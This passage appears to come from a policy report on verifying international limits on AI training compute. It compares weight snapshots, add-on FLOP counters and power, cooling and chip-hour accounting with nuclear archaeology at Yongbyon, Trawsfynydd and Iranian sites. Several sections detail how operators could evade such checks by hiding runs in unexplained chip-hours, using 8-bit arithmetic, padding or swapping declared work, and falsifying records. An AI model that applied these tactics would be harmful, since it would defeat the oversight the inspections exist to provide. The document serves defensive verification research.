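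The processors could also count FLOP. Each would keep a list of the chips whose results had reached its own chip, with the FLOP each had performed, and send the list along with any data it passed on. If one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total might reach 5,000 because it counts the first chip's work twice. Separate entries for the two chips give the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million sources would take only about 30 MB.

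This would make it harder to disguise one large run as several small ones, because the count would carry over with the weights from job to job. An operator could still try to reset the count by exporting the weights and bringing them back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors examine incoming data, or that the hardware accept only data whose hash is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per job and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP this way would take about 30 months.

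Add-on processors could reach data centers sooner than redesigned chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new AI chips with built-in monitoring would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. An add-on processor could plug into a spare slot in a server or replace the server's network card. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be ready to retrofit after less than two years of design and testing. It is easier to feed false data to a device in a spare slot than to one inside the chip, because the data pass through other components first. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, which measures power use.

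### Firmware, exemptions and untrusted chipmakers

Many existing chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so operators can't install snapshot firmware on them without the manufacturer's help. The manufacturer would have to write an update and prevent the chips from returning to older versions. Otherwise, an operator could remove the snapshot firmware before a forbidden run and restore it before the inspectors' next visit. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that advances whenever a chip runs without approved firmware, but the counter may require new hardware.

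The firmware also has to find the weights. Training programs store them in different parts of memory, and a program written to deceive could point to the wrong part. Shavit suggests recording the program along with the claimed location, so that inspectors can later check whether the two agree. A stricter rule would let chips run only programs that a trusted server had approved. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed locating deliberately disguised models as an open problem.

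AI chips also do work that involves no AI, such as climate modelling, and some operators would want exemptions for teaching or small experiments. Shavit concedes that some chips would need exemptions until inspectors can reliably recognize large-scale training, and that his guarantee covers only the chips an operator lets inspectors monitor. Moving non-AI work to processors unsuited to AI would avoid many exemptions. For simulations that must stay on AI chips, Baker and colleagues propose rerunning randomly chosen parts, much as inspectors would with training.

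The hardest problem between rival states is that the chipmaker could build in a hidden way to turn snapshots off, just as it could make a signed usage counter undercount. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design, but Baker and colleagues note that modern chips have up to 100 layers and that examining them quickly would be expensive.

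Separate processors reduce this problem because they can be much simpler than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two of them produce. They would also require several parties to approve each update. The United States and China could each supply one of the three processors, but they would still have to agree on who makes the third.

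## How nuclear inspectors exposed false operating histories

Weight snapshots can reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips were already saving them when the run began. But nuclear inspectors have worked out what facilities did years before their first visit, because nuclear reactions leave lasting changes in the surrounding materials, whether or not anyone planned to measure them.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

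North Korea first declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992. It said it had taken a few damaged fuel rods out of a small reactor at Yongbyon and, in spring 1990, had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from them in a single campaign. That is far too little for a bomb. It said nearly all the rest of the reactor's first load of fuel was still inside. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) describes how inspectors found that this account was false.

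A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons. To extract it, technicians dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves highly radioactive waste. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium.

These wipes revealed dates. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate:

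years since separation ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 5% means that about one year has passed since the plutonium was separated, 10% means two years and 16% means three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the samples should have given that date. Instead, they pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium didn't match the waste either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240, because some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron. Chemical separation doesn't change that share, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same fuel. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* puts the share at 2.4% in the plutonium and about 2.25% in the waste. At least some of the waste must have come from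 other fuel.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove boxes.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said only that there might be more plutonium than declared, "grams or kilograms". If the extra plutonium came from a research reactor nearby, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. But the main reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, and Albright estimates that fuel unloaded then could have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

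The missing waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea had disguised shortly before inspections began. It had covered one with earth and landscaping. At the other, it had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-story building, so inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw only one story.

North Korea refused to let inspectors examine either site properly, calling both military and objecting that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. In April 1993, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. It formally based this finding on the refusal of access, which was much easier to prove than the amount of hidden plutonium.

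The fuel still in the reactor gave inspectors one more chance to check its operating history. They wanted to take a few hundred rods from known positions and test whether the rods had been there since 1986. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the core around the clock with a new, faster machine, and offered inspectors rods from the storage pond instead. The unloading ruined the evidence, even though the rods survived. Rods near the center receive several times as much irradiation as those at the edge, so inspectors couldn't tell how long a rod had been in the reactor without knowing its position.

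### Measuring a reactor's lifetime output

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) argued that inspectors need physical evidence because operators can falsify any record and can alter computer files easily and without detection. He proposed measuring how neutrons had changed the permanent parts of a reactor.

Many plutonium reactors contain a large block of graphite, which slows the neutrons and normally stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Graphite contains tiny amounts of other elements, such as boron. The amount varies from block to block, but nature fixes the starting ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 at about 0.25. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs:

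ratio ≈ 0.25 × e^(−σΦ)

Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. For slow neutrons, σ is about 3.8 × 10^−21 square centimeters, so the ratio halves after about 1.8 × 10^20 neutrons per square centimeter. A computer model of the reactor then converts Φ into an estimate of how much plutonium the reactor produced.

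A powerful reactor uses up its boron-10 within a few years, so a test at the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales used titanium instead. The team measured 90 small samples from known positions in the core (Reid, Morgan and colleagues, 1999, *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report*). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the team did not know the operator's own plutonium figure. The team's estimate agreed with that figure within the margin of uncertainty.

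Fetter had expected the method to be accurate to within about 10%. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reports standard errors below 2% for graphite reactors whose design is well known. Researchers have also tried versions of the method on research reactors in Michigan and in Tbilisi, Georgia.

An estimate accurate to within 2% is useful for a small reactor. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) uses the Yongbyon reactor's operating history to estimate that it had made 77 kilograms of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9. An error of 2% would be about 1.5 kilograms, well below the 5 or 6 that the paper assumes each plutonium test explosion used. At a reactor that had made 10 tonnes, the same percentage error would be 200 kilograms, enough for dozens of bombs. Compute accounting has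 the same weakness at large data centers, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of compute.

An operator would find it hard to fake the result. Reid and colleagues note that several isotope ratios can serve as independent checks, so someone who added material to the core would have to get all of them right. But accidental contamination can also mislead inspectors. In Reid and colleagues' experiment, uranium from nearby buildings had contaminated two of the three types of graphite before the test began.

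The method gives a lifetime total rather than dates, and it fails if someone has dismantled the reactor. It also can't always identify the product. Fetter points out that a reactor's spare neutrons can make either plutonium or tritium, and that the two leave virtually the same evidence.

Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, since the same plant can make fuel for power stations or uranium for bombs. Fetter calculated that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the leftover uranium should be 10% to 12% higher after bomb production than after fuel production. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore also varies by more than 10%. Two decades later, Wood and colleagues still considered the methods for enrichment far less mature than those for plutonium.

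South Africa, which had built and then given up nuclear weapons, gave the IAEA thousands of pages of operating records. But poor measurements of its enrichment waste left an uncertainty of 526 kilograms in how much uranium-235 it should have had, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. The IAEA found South Africa's declaration consistent with the records in 1993, but fully measuring the waste and accounting for all the bomb-grade uranium took several more years.

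### Iranian sites cleaned before inspectors came

Handling uranium scatters microscopic particles that are very difficult to remove completely. In November 2018, satellite images began to show scraping and landscaping at Turquzabad, a storage site in Tehran. The IAEA took samples there three months later and still found man-made uranium particles, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Some were low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, which forms in reactors.

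The evidence at Varamin lasted much longer. The IAEA believes that Iran processed uranium there from 1999 to 2003. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004, but samples taken in August 2020 still contained man-made uranium particles. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so almost none of it decayed in those 16 years.

Even with the particles as evidence, the IAEA doesn't know where the material from Turquzabad went. Iran responded in 2025 that its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a malicious act was involved in the contamination. A particle can't show who brought it to a site, so a government can try to explain away physical evidence too.

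Cleaning worked much better at a third site, Lavisan-Shian, where extensive clearing and levelling in 2003 and 2004 left so little to examine that the IAEA later saw "no verification value" in another visit. The agency still assessed that Iran had drilled and processed undeclared uranium metal there, but it stopped pursuing the question in 2022, citing the levelling, the time that had passed and Iran's lack of cooperation. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) stresses that the agency does not regard the matter as resolved.

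### Gases that set a deadline

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that seismometers couldn't always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

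The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, covers underground nuclear tests. Its inspectors would look for radioactive gases seeping through cracks in the rock. Xenon-133, a product of the explosion, has a half-life of about 5.2 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock, has a half-life of about 35 days. The share of either gas left after t days is 2^(−t ÷ half-life).

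| Days after the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 89% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 30% |
| 130 | Almost none | 8% |
| 365 | None | 0.07% |

The timetable for inspections reflects how quickly such evidence fades. The treaty's executive council must decide on a request within 96 hours, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, which can be extended by another 70. Xenon is useful for the first few weeks and argon for several months, although the gases may take days or weeks to reach the surface. Medical isotope plants also release xenon-133, so inspectors have to compare it with other xenon isotopes to identify its source.

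Inspectors can use such short-lived traces after a nuclear test because seismometers usually detect the explosion within minutes and show roughly where to look. The traces would be useless to inspectors who came only once a year. Inspectors looking for a secret training run have no comparable signal to guide them.

### Why computing traces are weaker

Xenon decays at a fixed rate, so an inspector can calculate how much should be left. Computing traces have no fixed rate of decay, since one setting can determine whether a scheduler keeps its job records forever or deletes them within hours. A data center operator can also make an encrypted drive unreadable in less than a second, whereas Iran left particles behind at Varamin even after demolishing buildings there.

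Data also don't age the way plutonium does. Plutonium separated in 1989 contains more americium than plutonium separated in 1991, but a copy made today of a two-year-old checkpoint is identical to the original.

The other weakness is that permitted and forbidden computing leave much the same traces. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how dangerous a capability is, not just whether a substance is present. This objection is weaker against a FLOP ceiling, because inspectors would only have to measure how much computing was done, but one forbidden run can still look like several permitted ones.

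Part of the nuclear inspectors' advantage came from the rules rather than from physics. Separating plutonium wasn't forbidden in itself, but North Korea had to declare its nuclear material, so evidence of undeclared separation was damaging even if inspectors couldn't tell how much plutonium was involved. An AI agreement that lets operators run small training jobs without reporting them gives up this advantage. If operators had to declare every job, a fragment of a checkpoint from an undeclared one would be far more incriminating.

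A few computing traces come closer to the nuclear kind.

| Nuclear trace | Closest computing trace | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Isotope ratios in graphite | Chip wear | Wear has no fixed relation to FLOP, and rest undoes some of it |
| Uranium particles at a cleaned site | Checkpoint fragments in flash memory | A drive may erase them during normal use |
| Americium in plutonium | A model's memorization of recent training data | It shows the order of training, not the date |
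| The plutonium itself | Final weights | Anyone who has the weights can copy them and send them over a network |

Memorization, which Choi and colleagues use to test training transcripts, is the most interesting of these because training itself produces it. But it helps inspectors only if the operator has kept a series of checkpoints, whereas North Korea's technicians left americium in the glove boxes unintentionally.

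### Traces added by design

AI could eventually be easier to inspect than plutonium, because engineers can design a chip to record almost anything but can't choose which isotopes plutonium decays into. Graphite reveals only a reactor's lifetime output, while a weight snapshot with a signed hash could show what was in a chip's memory at a particular moment. Daley likewise envisages tamper-evident records and chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the details of the training.

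Nuclear engineers can also add traces to a reactor. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt discuss "monitor tags", small pieces of material that inspectors would place in the core and collect later, containing isotopes chosen to measure neutrons precisely. The tags are still a concept and would need the operator's cooperation, but neutrons would change them whatever software the operator ran. A chip's records, however, depend on circuits and firmware, which may come from a company in one of the rival states.

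More informative records can also be harder for states to accept. Daley warns that evidence which gives one side more assurance may expose the other's secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves more uncertainty. North Korea made a similar complaint in 1993, saying that inspecting the suspected waste sites would set a precedent for inspecting military ones.

Designed traces also hold no record of what happened before they were installed. The graphite at Trawsfynydd had been absorbing neutrons for decades before anyone took samples to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had produced. Chips that have never taken weight snapshots hold no comparable record, so snapshots couldn't help inspectors check a state's declaration of the models it trained before an agreement began.

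## Cross-checking power, cooling and compute records

Inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false partly because its plutonium didn't match its waste. A data center's power, cooling and compute records also have to match, because the electricity it uses determines how much heat it gives off and limits how much its chips can compute. A record that proves little on its own can therefore contradict another.

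### What has to balance

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Batteries can delay this, but over a day or more

grid electricity + electricity generated on site = heat removed

Only part of the electricity reaches the AI chips:

energy used by AI chips = site total − cooling − losses in power supplies − other equipment

The chips' time has to balance too:

chip-hours available = verified work + idle time + unexplained hours

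At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and other losses, a site with 100,000 H100s draws 140 MW and uses about 302 GWh in 90 days.

If the operator brings in extra power through a cable that bypasses the meter, the site gives off more heat than the metered electricity can explain. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest checking power readings against the cooling equipment and the heat emitted. Where water carries the heat out of the building,

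heat per second = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

Removing 140 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.3 tonnes of water a second. Inspectors could fix a sealed flow meter and two thermometers to the pipes. An error of 0.1°C in the temperature rise would put their heat estimate off by 1.4 MW, so they could probably notice a hidden power supply for a few thousand chips.

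Many sites cool this water by evaporating some of it, and the water company measures how much they buy. Baker and colleagues cite 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour for evaporative cooling, which comes to between 540 and 880 million liters in 90 days at this site. That range is far too wide to reveal a small hidden run. Water records are better for testing a claim that the site stood idle for a month, because evaporation would have nearly stopped. Some sites instead use chillers that need more electricity but evaporate no water, so they leave no such record.

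Estimating the chips' energy by subtracting other uses from the site total adds error with each subtraction. In this example, cooling and other losses account for about 86 GWh. If the inspector's estimate of them is off by 5%, the error is 4.3 GWh, enough energy for a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Metering only the AI chips would avoid the subtraction, but Baker and colleagues note that it may require redesigning servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply.

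### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

The energy balance shows how heavily a site's computers were used, but a limit on training also requires an account of what they were used for. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI development depends on such an account, even a rule that only delays a company's internal use of new models, because the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

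Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting. The simplest counts the hours when chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on each server's power strip, and assumes that the declared work ran about as efficiently as possible:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

The declared FLOP include only work inspectors have verified, for example by rerunning random samples. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s declares 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, and the inspector assumes 40% utilization.

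available: 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

accounted for: 2.9 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.40) = 201 million chip-hours

The remaining 15 million chip-hours, or 7%, could hold a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The utilization figure is the weak point. If the chips really reached 45%, the declared work took only 179 million chip-hours, and the hidden run could also use the chips more efficiently. The table shows how quickly the hidden capacity grows, including for a hidden run that uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed.

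| True utilization | Chip-hours the declared work took | Chip-hours left | Hidden capacity, 16-bit | Hidden capacity, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 201 million | 15 million | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 45% | 179 million | 37 million | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 161 million | 55 million | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |

These figures are plausible. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization commonly reaches around 50% in training and ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all AI workloads. They suggest basing the assumed utilization on the best results from similar work and on theoretical models of the hardware, but expect significant error to remain.

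### Which ceilings the method can check

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among its ways to check how chips are used. Its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is too low to verify this way at a large site. Even in the table's most favorable case, the hidden capacity is about 20 times the ceiling. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the inspector would have to account for all but 0.3% of the chip-hours and know utilization to within about 0.1 percentage points.

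With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and 45% utilization, the gap is too small for a forbidden 16-bit run but large enough for an 8-bit one. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP needs no accounting within a single 90-day period, because the whole site couldn't reach it in that time at realistic utilization.

Unexplained chip-hours also add up over time and across sites. An operator that used 15 million of them in each of four quarters could complete a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and it could do the same at other sites. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes a way to detect developers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation, based on what cloud providers can plausibly observe. A state that owns its data centers has no outside cloud provider to observe it, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unexplained hours across periods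 and sites.

Even a gap well below the ceiling may matter. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a small amount of hidden compute could turn a much larger amount of declared inference into training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that verifying only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, won't be enough.

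### Estimating operations from power

The second method avoids guessing utilization by calculating how many operations the chips performed from the energy they used:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(M(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the chips' power at time t, and e is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. M(t) stands for the measurements from which inspectors estimate e, such as the chips' temperature and wear. The integral adds up the operations over the whole period. The inspector then compares the total with

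operations accounted for = declared FLOP × (hardware utilization ÷ utilization)

Hardware utilization counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. Training programs often repeat operations because they discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight and token, 2 are for running the model and 4 are for calculating the adjustments to the weights. If the program runs the whole model twice, the chips perform 8 FLOP per weight and token, and the ratio in the formula is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33.

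An operator can exploit this allowance. If the inspector accepts a ratio of 1.33 for the declared 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP but the program repeated no work, the operator can pass off about 10^26 other operations as repetition. If she allows for no repetition, an honest operator whose program does repeat work appears to have hidden the same amount. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a maximum ratio in advance. The method suits inference better, because inference normally repeats no work.

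The larger difficulty is that e, the energy per operation, varies. On an A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, but even among 16-bit operations the energy varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers being multiplied. They then calculated how much undeclared work a reading of total energy could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format.

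| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the reading can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Also reruns the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Also assumes the hidden work resembles two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also assumes the chip was never cold and unused | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit work runs faster than declared 16-bit work. It's a worst case and may be unattainable, but in tests the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the energy of an honest run. The lower figures apply only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no independent way to measure it is ready for use. Without that measurement, rerunning the work leaves the figure near 1. If 0.059 held across the site with 100,000 H100s, it would still allow about 4.6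 × 10^25 hidden operations in 90 days.

A smaller experiment seems far more encouraging. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* (2026) reports a median error of 10.4% in estimating training FLOP on two V100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, across 88 training setups. Power readings provided most of the useful information, and a simple formula was more accurate without the memory and network readings. When the experimenter disguised the training, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

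The V100 experiment estimated the size of realistic training jobs that kept the chips busy, after calibration on similar jobs, whereas Kimpson and colleagues allowed the operator to mix declared and undeclared work however it chose. An inspector facing a state should plan for that kind of mixing, though the V100 experiment gives a better idea of how the method would perform at sites with honest operators.

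### Matching physical signatures

The third method accounts for chip-hours by their physical signature, such as the pattern of power use or network traffic over time:

chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours whose signature matches verified work

Inspectors could obtain the expected signature by running the declared work on similar chips of their own. Gargiulo and Kulp's supply-current experiment showed how much such patterns can reveal on one chip. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested whether the patterns carry over to other models. A program developed using only power traces from the training of Llama models rated the training of Qwen models as similar, and inference and the training of an image model as less similar. The training of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary.

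This is useful for checking what kind of work a chip did, but less useful for checking how much it did. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could condense the declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the remaining chip time for something else. They think researchers need to find out whether this is feasible.

Signatures could still make the first method more reliable. If an operator finds a faster way to do its declared work, the inspector's utilization figure becomes too low, but the faster program may also have an unfamiliar signature. The first two methods are harder to combine for training. One assumes the fastest possible program and the other assumes a program that repeats little work, but the fastest programs often repeat work to save memory.

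### A false history with many record holders

Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s used all of them for a forbidden 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP and later claimed that the chips were off for repairs. To support that claim, it would have to change or explain all the following records.

| Record | What contradicts an idle month | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs and chip counters | 70 million chip-hours of work | Operator |
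| Electricity | About 97 GWh | Utility and grid operator |
| Cooling water | 175 to 280 million liters, if the site uses evaporation | Water company |
| Generator fuel | Deliveries for a month of full load, if the site makes its own power | Pipeline company or fuel supplier |
| Spare parts | Orders and warranty claims for parts that failed | Chipmaker and other suppliers |
| Staffing | Normal shifts, and technicians who remember the month | Employees and contractors |
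| Satellite images | Spinning fans, vapor or warm cooling units | Imaging companies and foreign governments |

Changing only some of the records creates new contradictions. If the utility deletes 97 GWh from its records but the water company's figures stay the same, the site seems to have evaporated a normal month's water while using hardly any electricity. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the site's water use per kilowatt-hour with the same month in other years.

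Orders for spare parts would be hard for the forger to explain because chips that are off seldom break. Some of the 1,400 or so interruptions expected in this run would have required new parts. A few orders would fit the story about repairs, but steady orders to replace parts that had failed under load would not. Large AI projects also tend to have hundreds of employees, according to Baker and colleagues. An interviewer could ask technicians separately what they replaced that month and compare their answers with the suppliers' records.

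A government that controls both the electricity and water companies may be able to falsify both sets of figures quickly, but it would find it much harder to change a foreign chipmaker's warranty database.

Shorter runs leave fewer contradictions in the records. The site could complete a run at the draft treaty's ceiling in about seven hours. The run would use only 1% of a month's water, and few parts would fail in that time. A utility that records electricity use every 15 minutes would still have 28 readings that contradict a claim that the chips were off.

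A smarter operator would claim that the chips had been serving customers, because the records of electricity, water, fuel and parts, and the images, would then need no changes. Having several of these records also adds less evidence than it might seem, since electricity, heat and water all measure the same energy. If they agree, the inspector can be confident about how much energy was used, but the agreement doesn't help her tell which operations used it.

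The cross-checks are still valuable because they stop the operator from claiming that the chips were off. It has to declare 29 days of permitted work on 100,000 chips instead, which is harder to prove because compute accounting requires it to produce that work. Inspectors can rerun samples of the supposed queries. If the operator also had to lodge hashes of its records at the time, it would have needed to invent any fake queries during the run.

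### Padded work, idle time and inefficiency

An operator that can't account for some chip-hours can try to exaggerate how much computing its permitted work used. It might declare the same work more than once, include calculations that contribute nothing to the result, or claim to have used a large model for answers that a simpler method could predict. To counter these tactics, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors limit near-duplicate jobs, search the code for unused calculations, and require the large model's intermediate results to match on a rerun. They consider unused calculations the hardest of the three to detect.

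Power readings leave operators a subtler way to hide work, because the same reading may fit different amounts of different tasks. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have performed 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and another could have performed 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it actually swapped the tasks and performed 200 of each, so half the operations are hidden. Inspectors can counter this by rejecting a declaration if dividing the work differently would have produced more of every task.

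Idle time is easier to check. Dean and Larsen define it to include spare chips kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use, and their hypothetical company reports 7%. That equals the whole gap in the example above, so an operator could hide a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP by reporting an ordinary amount of idle time.

An idle chip uses much less power than a busy one. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, with the highest reading just after heavy work, compared with up to 400 watts at full load. The inspector should therefore ask which chips were idle and when, and compare the answer with readings from sealed meters on those racks. A new rack that hasn't started work should draw almost nothing. A site-wide total of idle hours is much harder to test.

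An operator may also claim that its software was inefficient. Inspectors can reject the excess hours by counting only those each job would need at the best achievable utilization, but some inefficiency is justified. A service that must answer quickly may process fewer queries at once, which wastes part of the chip's capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could help confirm that they received fast answers. For operators that lack the expertise to write efficient software, they propose technical help, perhaps with compensation. Rival states may hesitate to offer this help because it would also make the other side's permitted AI work cheaper.

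### How often honest sites would look guilty

Strict assumptions make cheating harder to hide, but they can also make honest operators look like cheats. Suppose the operator in the example reached 40% utilization, but the inspector assumes 45% to be safe. She would calculate that its work took only 179 million chip-hours when it actually took 201 million, and the remaining 22 million would look like a hidden run.

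Software that smooths a site's power use can also cause false alarms. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a program that fills short pauses in training with small calculations so that the site's power doesn't suddenly drop. These calculations use energy and add operations but usually produce nothing that the operator could declare as useful work. The operator would have to declare the filler program, and inspectors would have to limit how much energy the operator could attribute to it.

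The number of false alarms depends on where inspectors set the limit for unexplained hours. Suppose that, after inspectors allow for normal idle time, the unexplained hours in honest reports vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2% of a site's chip-hours. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's catalog would produce 344 quarterly reports a year, and about eight honest reports a year would exceed a 4% limit. Only one every two years would exceed a 6% limit, but a site with 100,000 H100s could then hide 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve an error of 6%.

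Averaging several reports helps if the errors are random. Over four quarters the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 1%, and an operator that diverted 4% every quarter would stand out. But an incorrect utilization figure produces the same gap in every report, as steady diversion would, so averaging doesn't remove it.

### Responding to an unexplained gap

Honest sites will sometimes exceed the limit, so a gap should start an investigation but not count as proof of a violation. The investigation should begin with an order to preserve records. Some monitoring and grid data last only a week or two, so the evidence that would explain the gap could be gone after a month of correspondence about it.

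The next step on Baker and colleagues' list is to ask for clarification. Past arms control agreements set up standing commissions of experts for this, where states could discuss an anomaly without making a public accusation. If the answer isn't convincing, inspectors could rerun a larger sample of the declared work, read more meters and interview more staff at that site. The extra burden gives honest operators a reason to keep their records in order.

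When nuclear inspectors can't resolve a discrepancy, they may measure all the material at a facility again. Inspectors at a data center can recount the chips but not past chip-hours. For those they depend on whatever records survive, so the agreement has to specify in advance what happens if the records can't resolve a discrepancy.

More intrusive checks might then include having people read the declarations that normally only a program examines. Baker and colleagues would start with the operator's own employees, who may already have access, and let inspectors read the code only later. Inspectors could also demand that some or all of the chips stay off during the investigation. This would stop a run in progress at the declared site, but it would not affect a model already copied elsewhere. It would also be very costly if the operator is innocent.

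If a site repeatedly fails to account for its chips, the agreement could require it to keep some of them off until it can account for them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar rule, under which chips lose power if inspectors can't verify them, and inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off. Reducing the example site to 10,000 working H100s would make the remaining accounts much easier to check, because a run at the draft treaty's ceiling would use ten times as large a share of the chip-hours.
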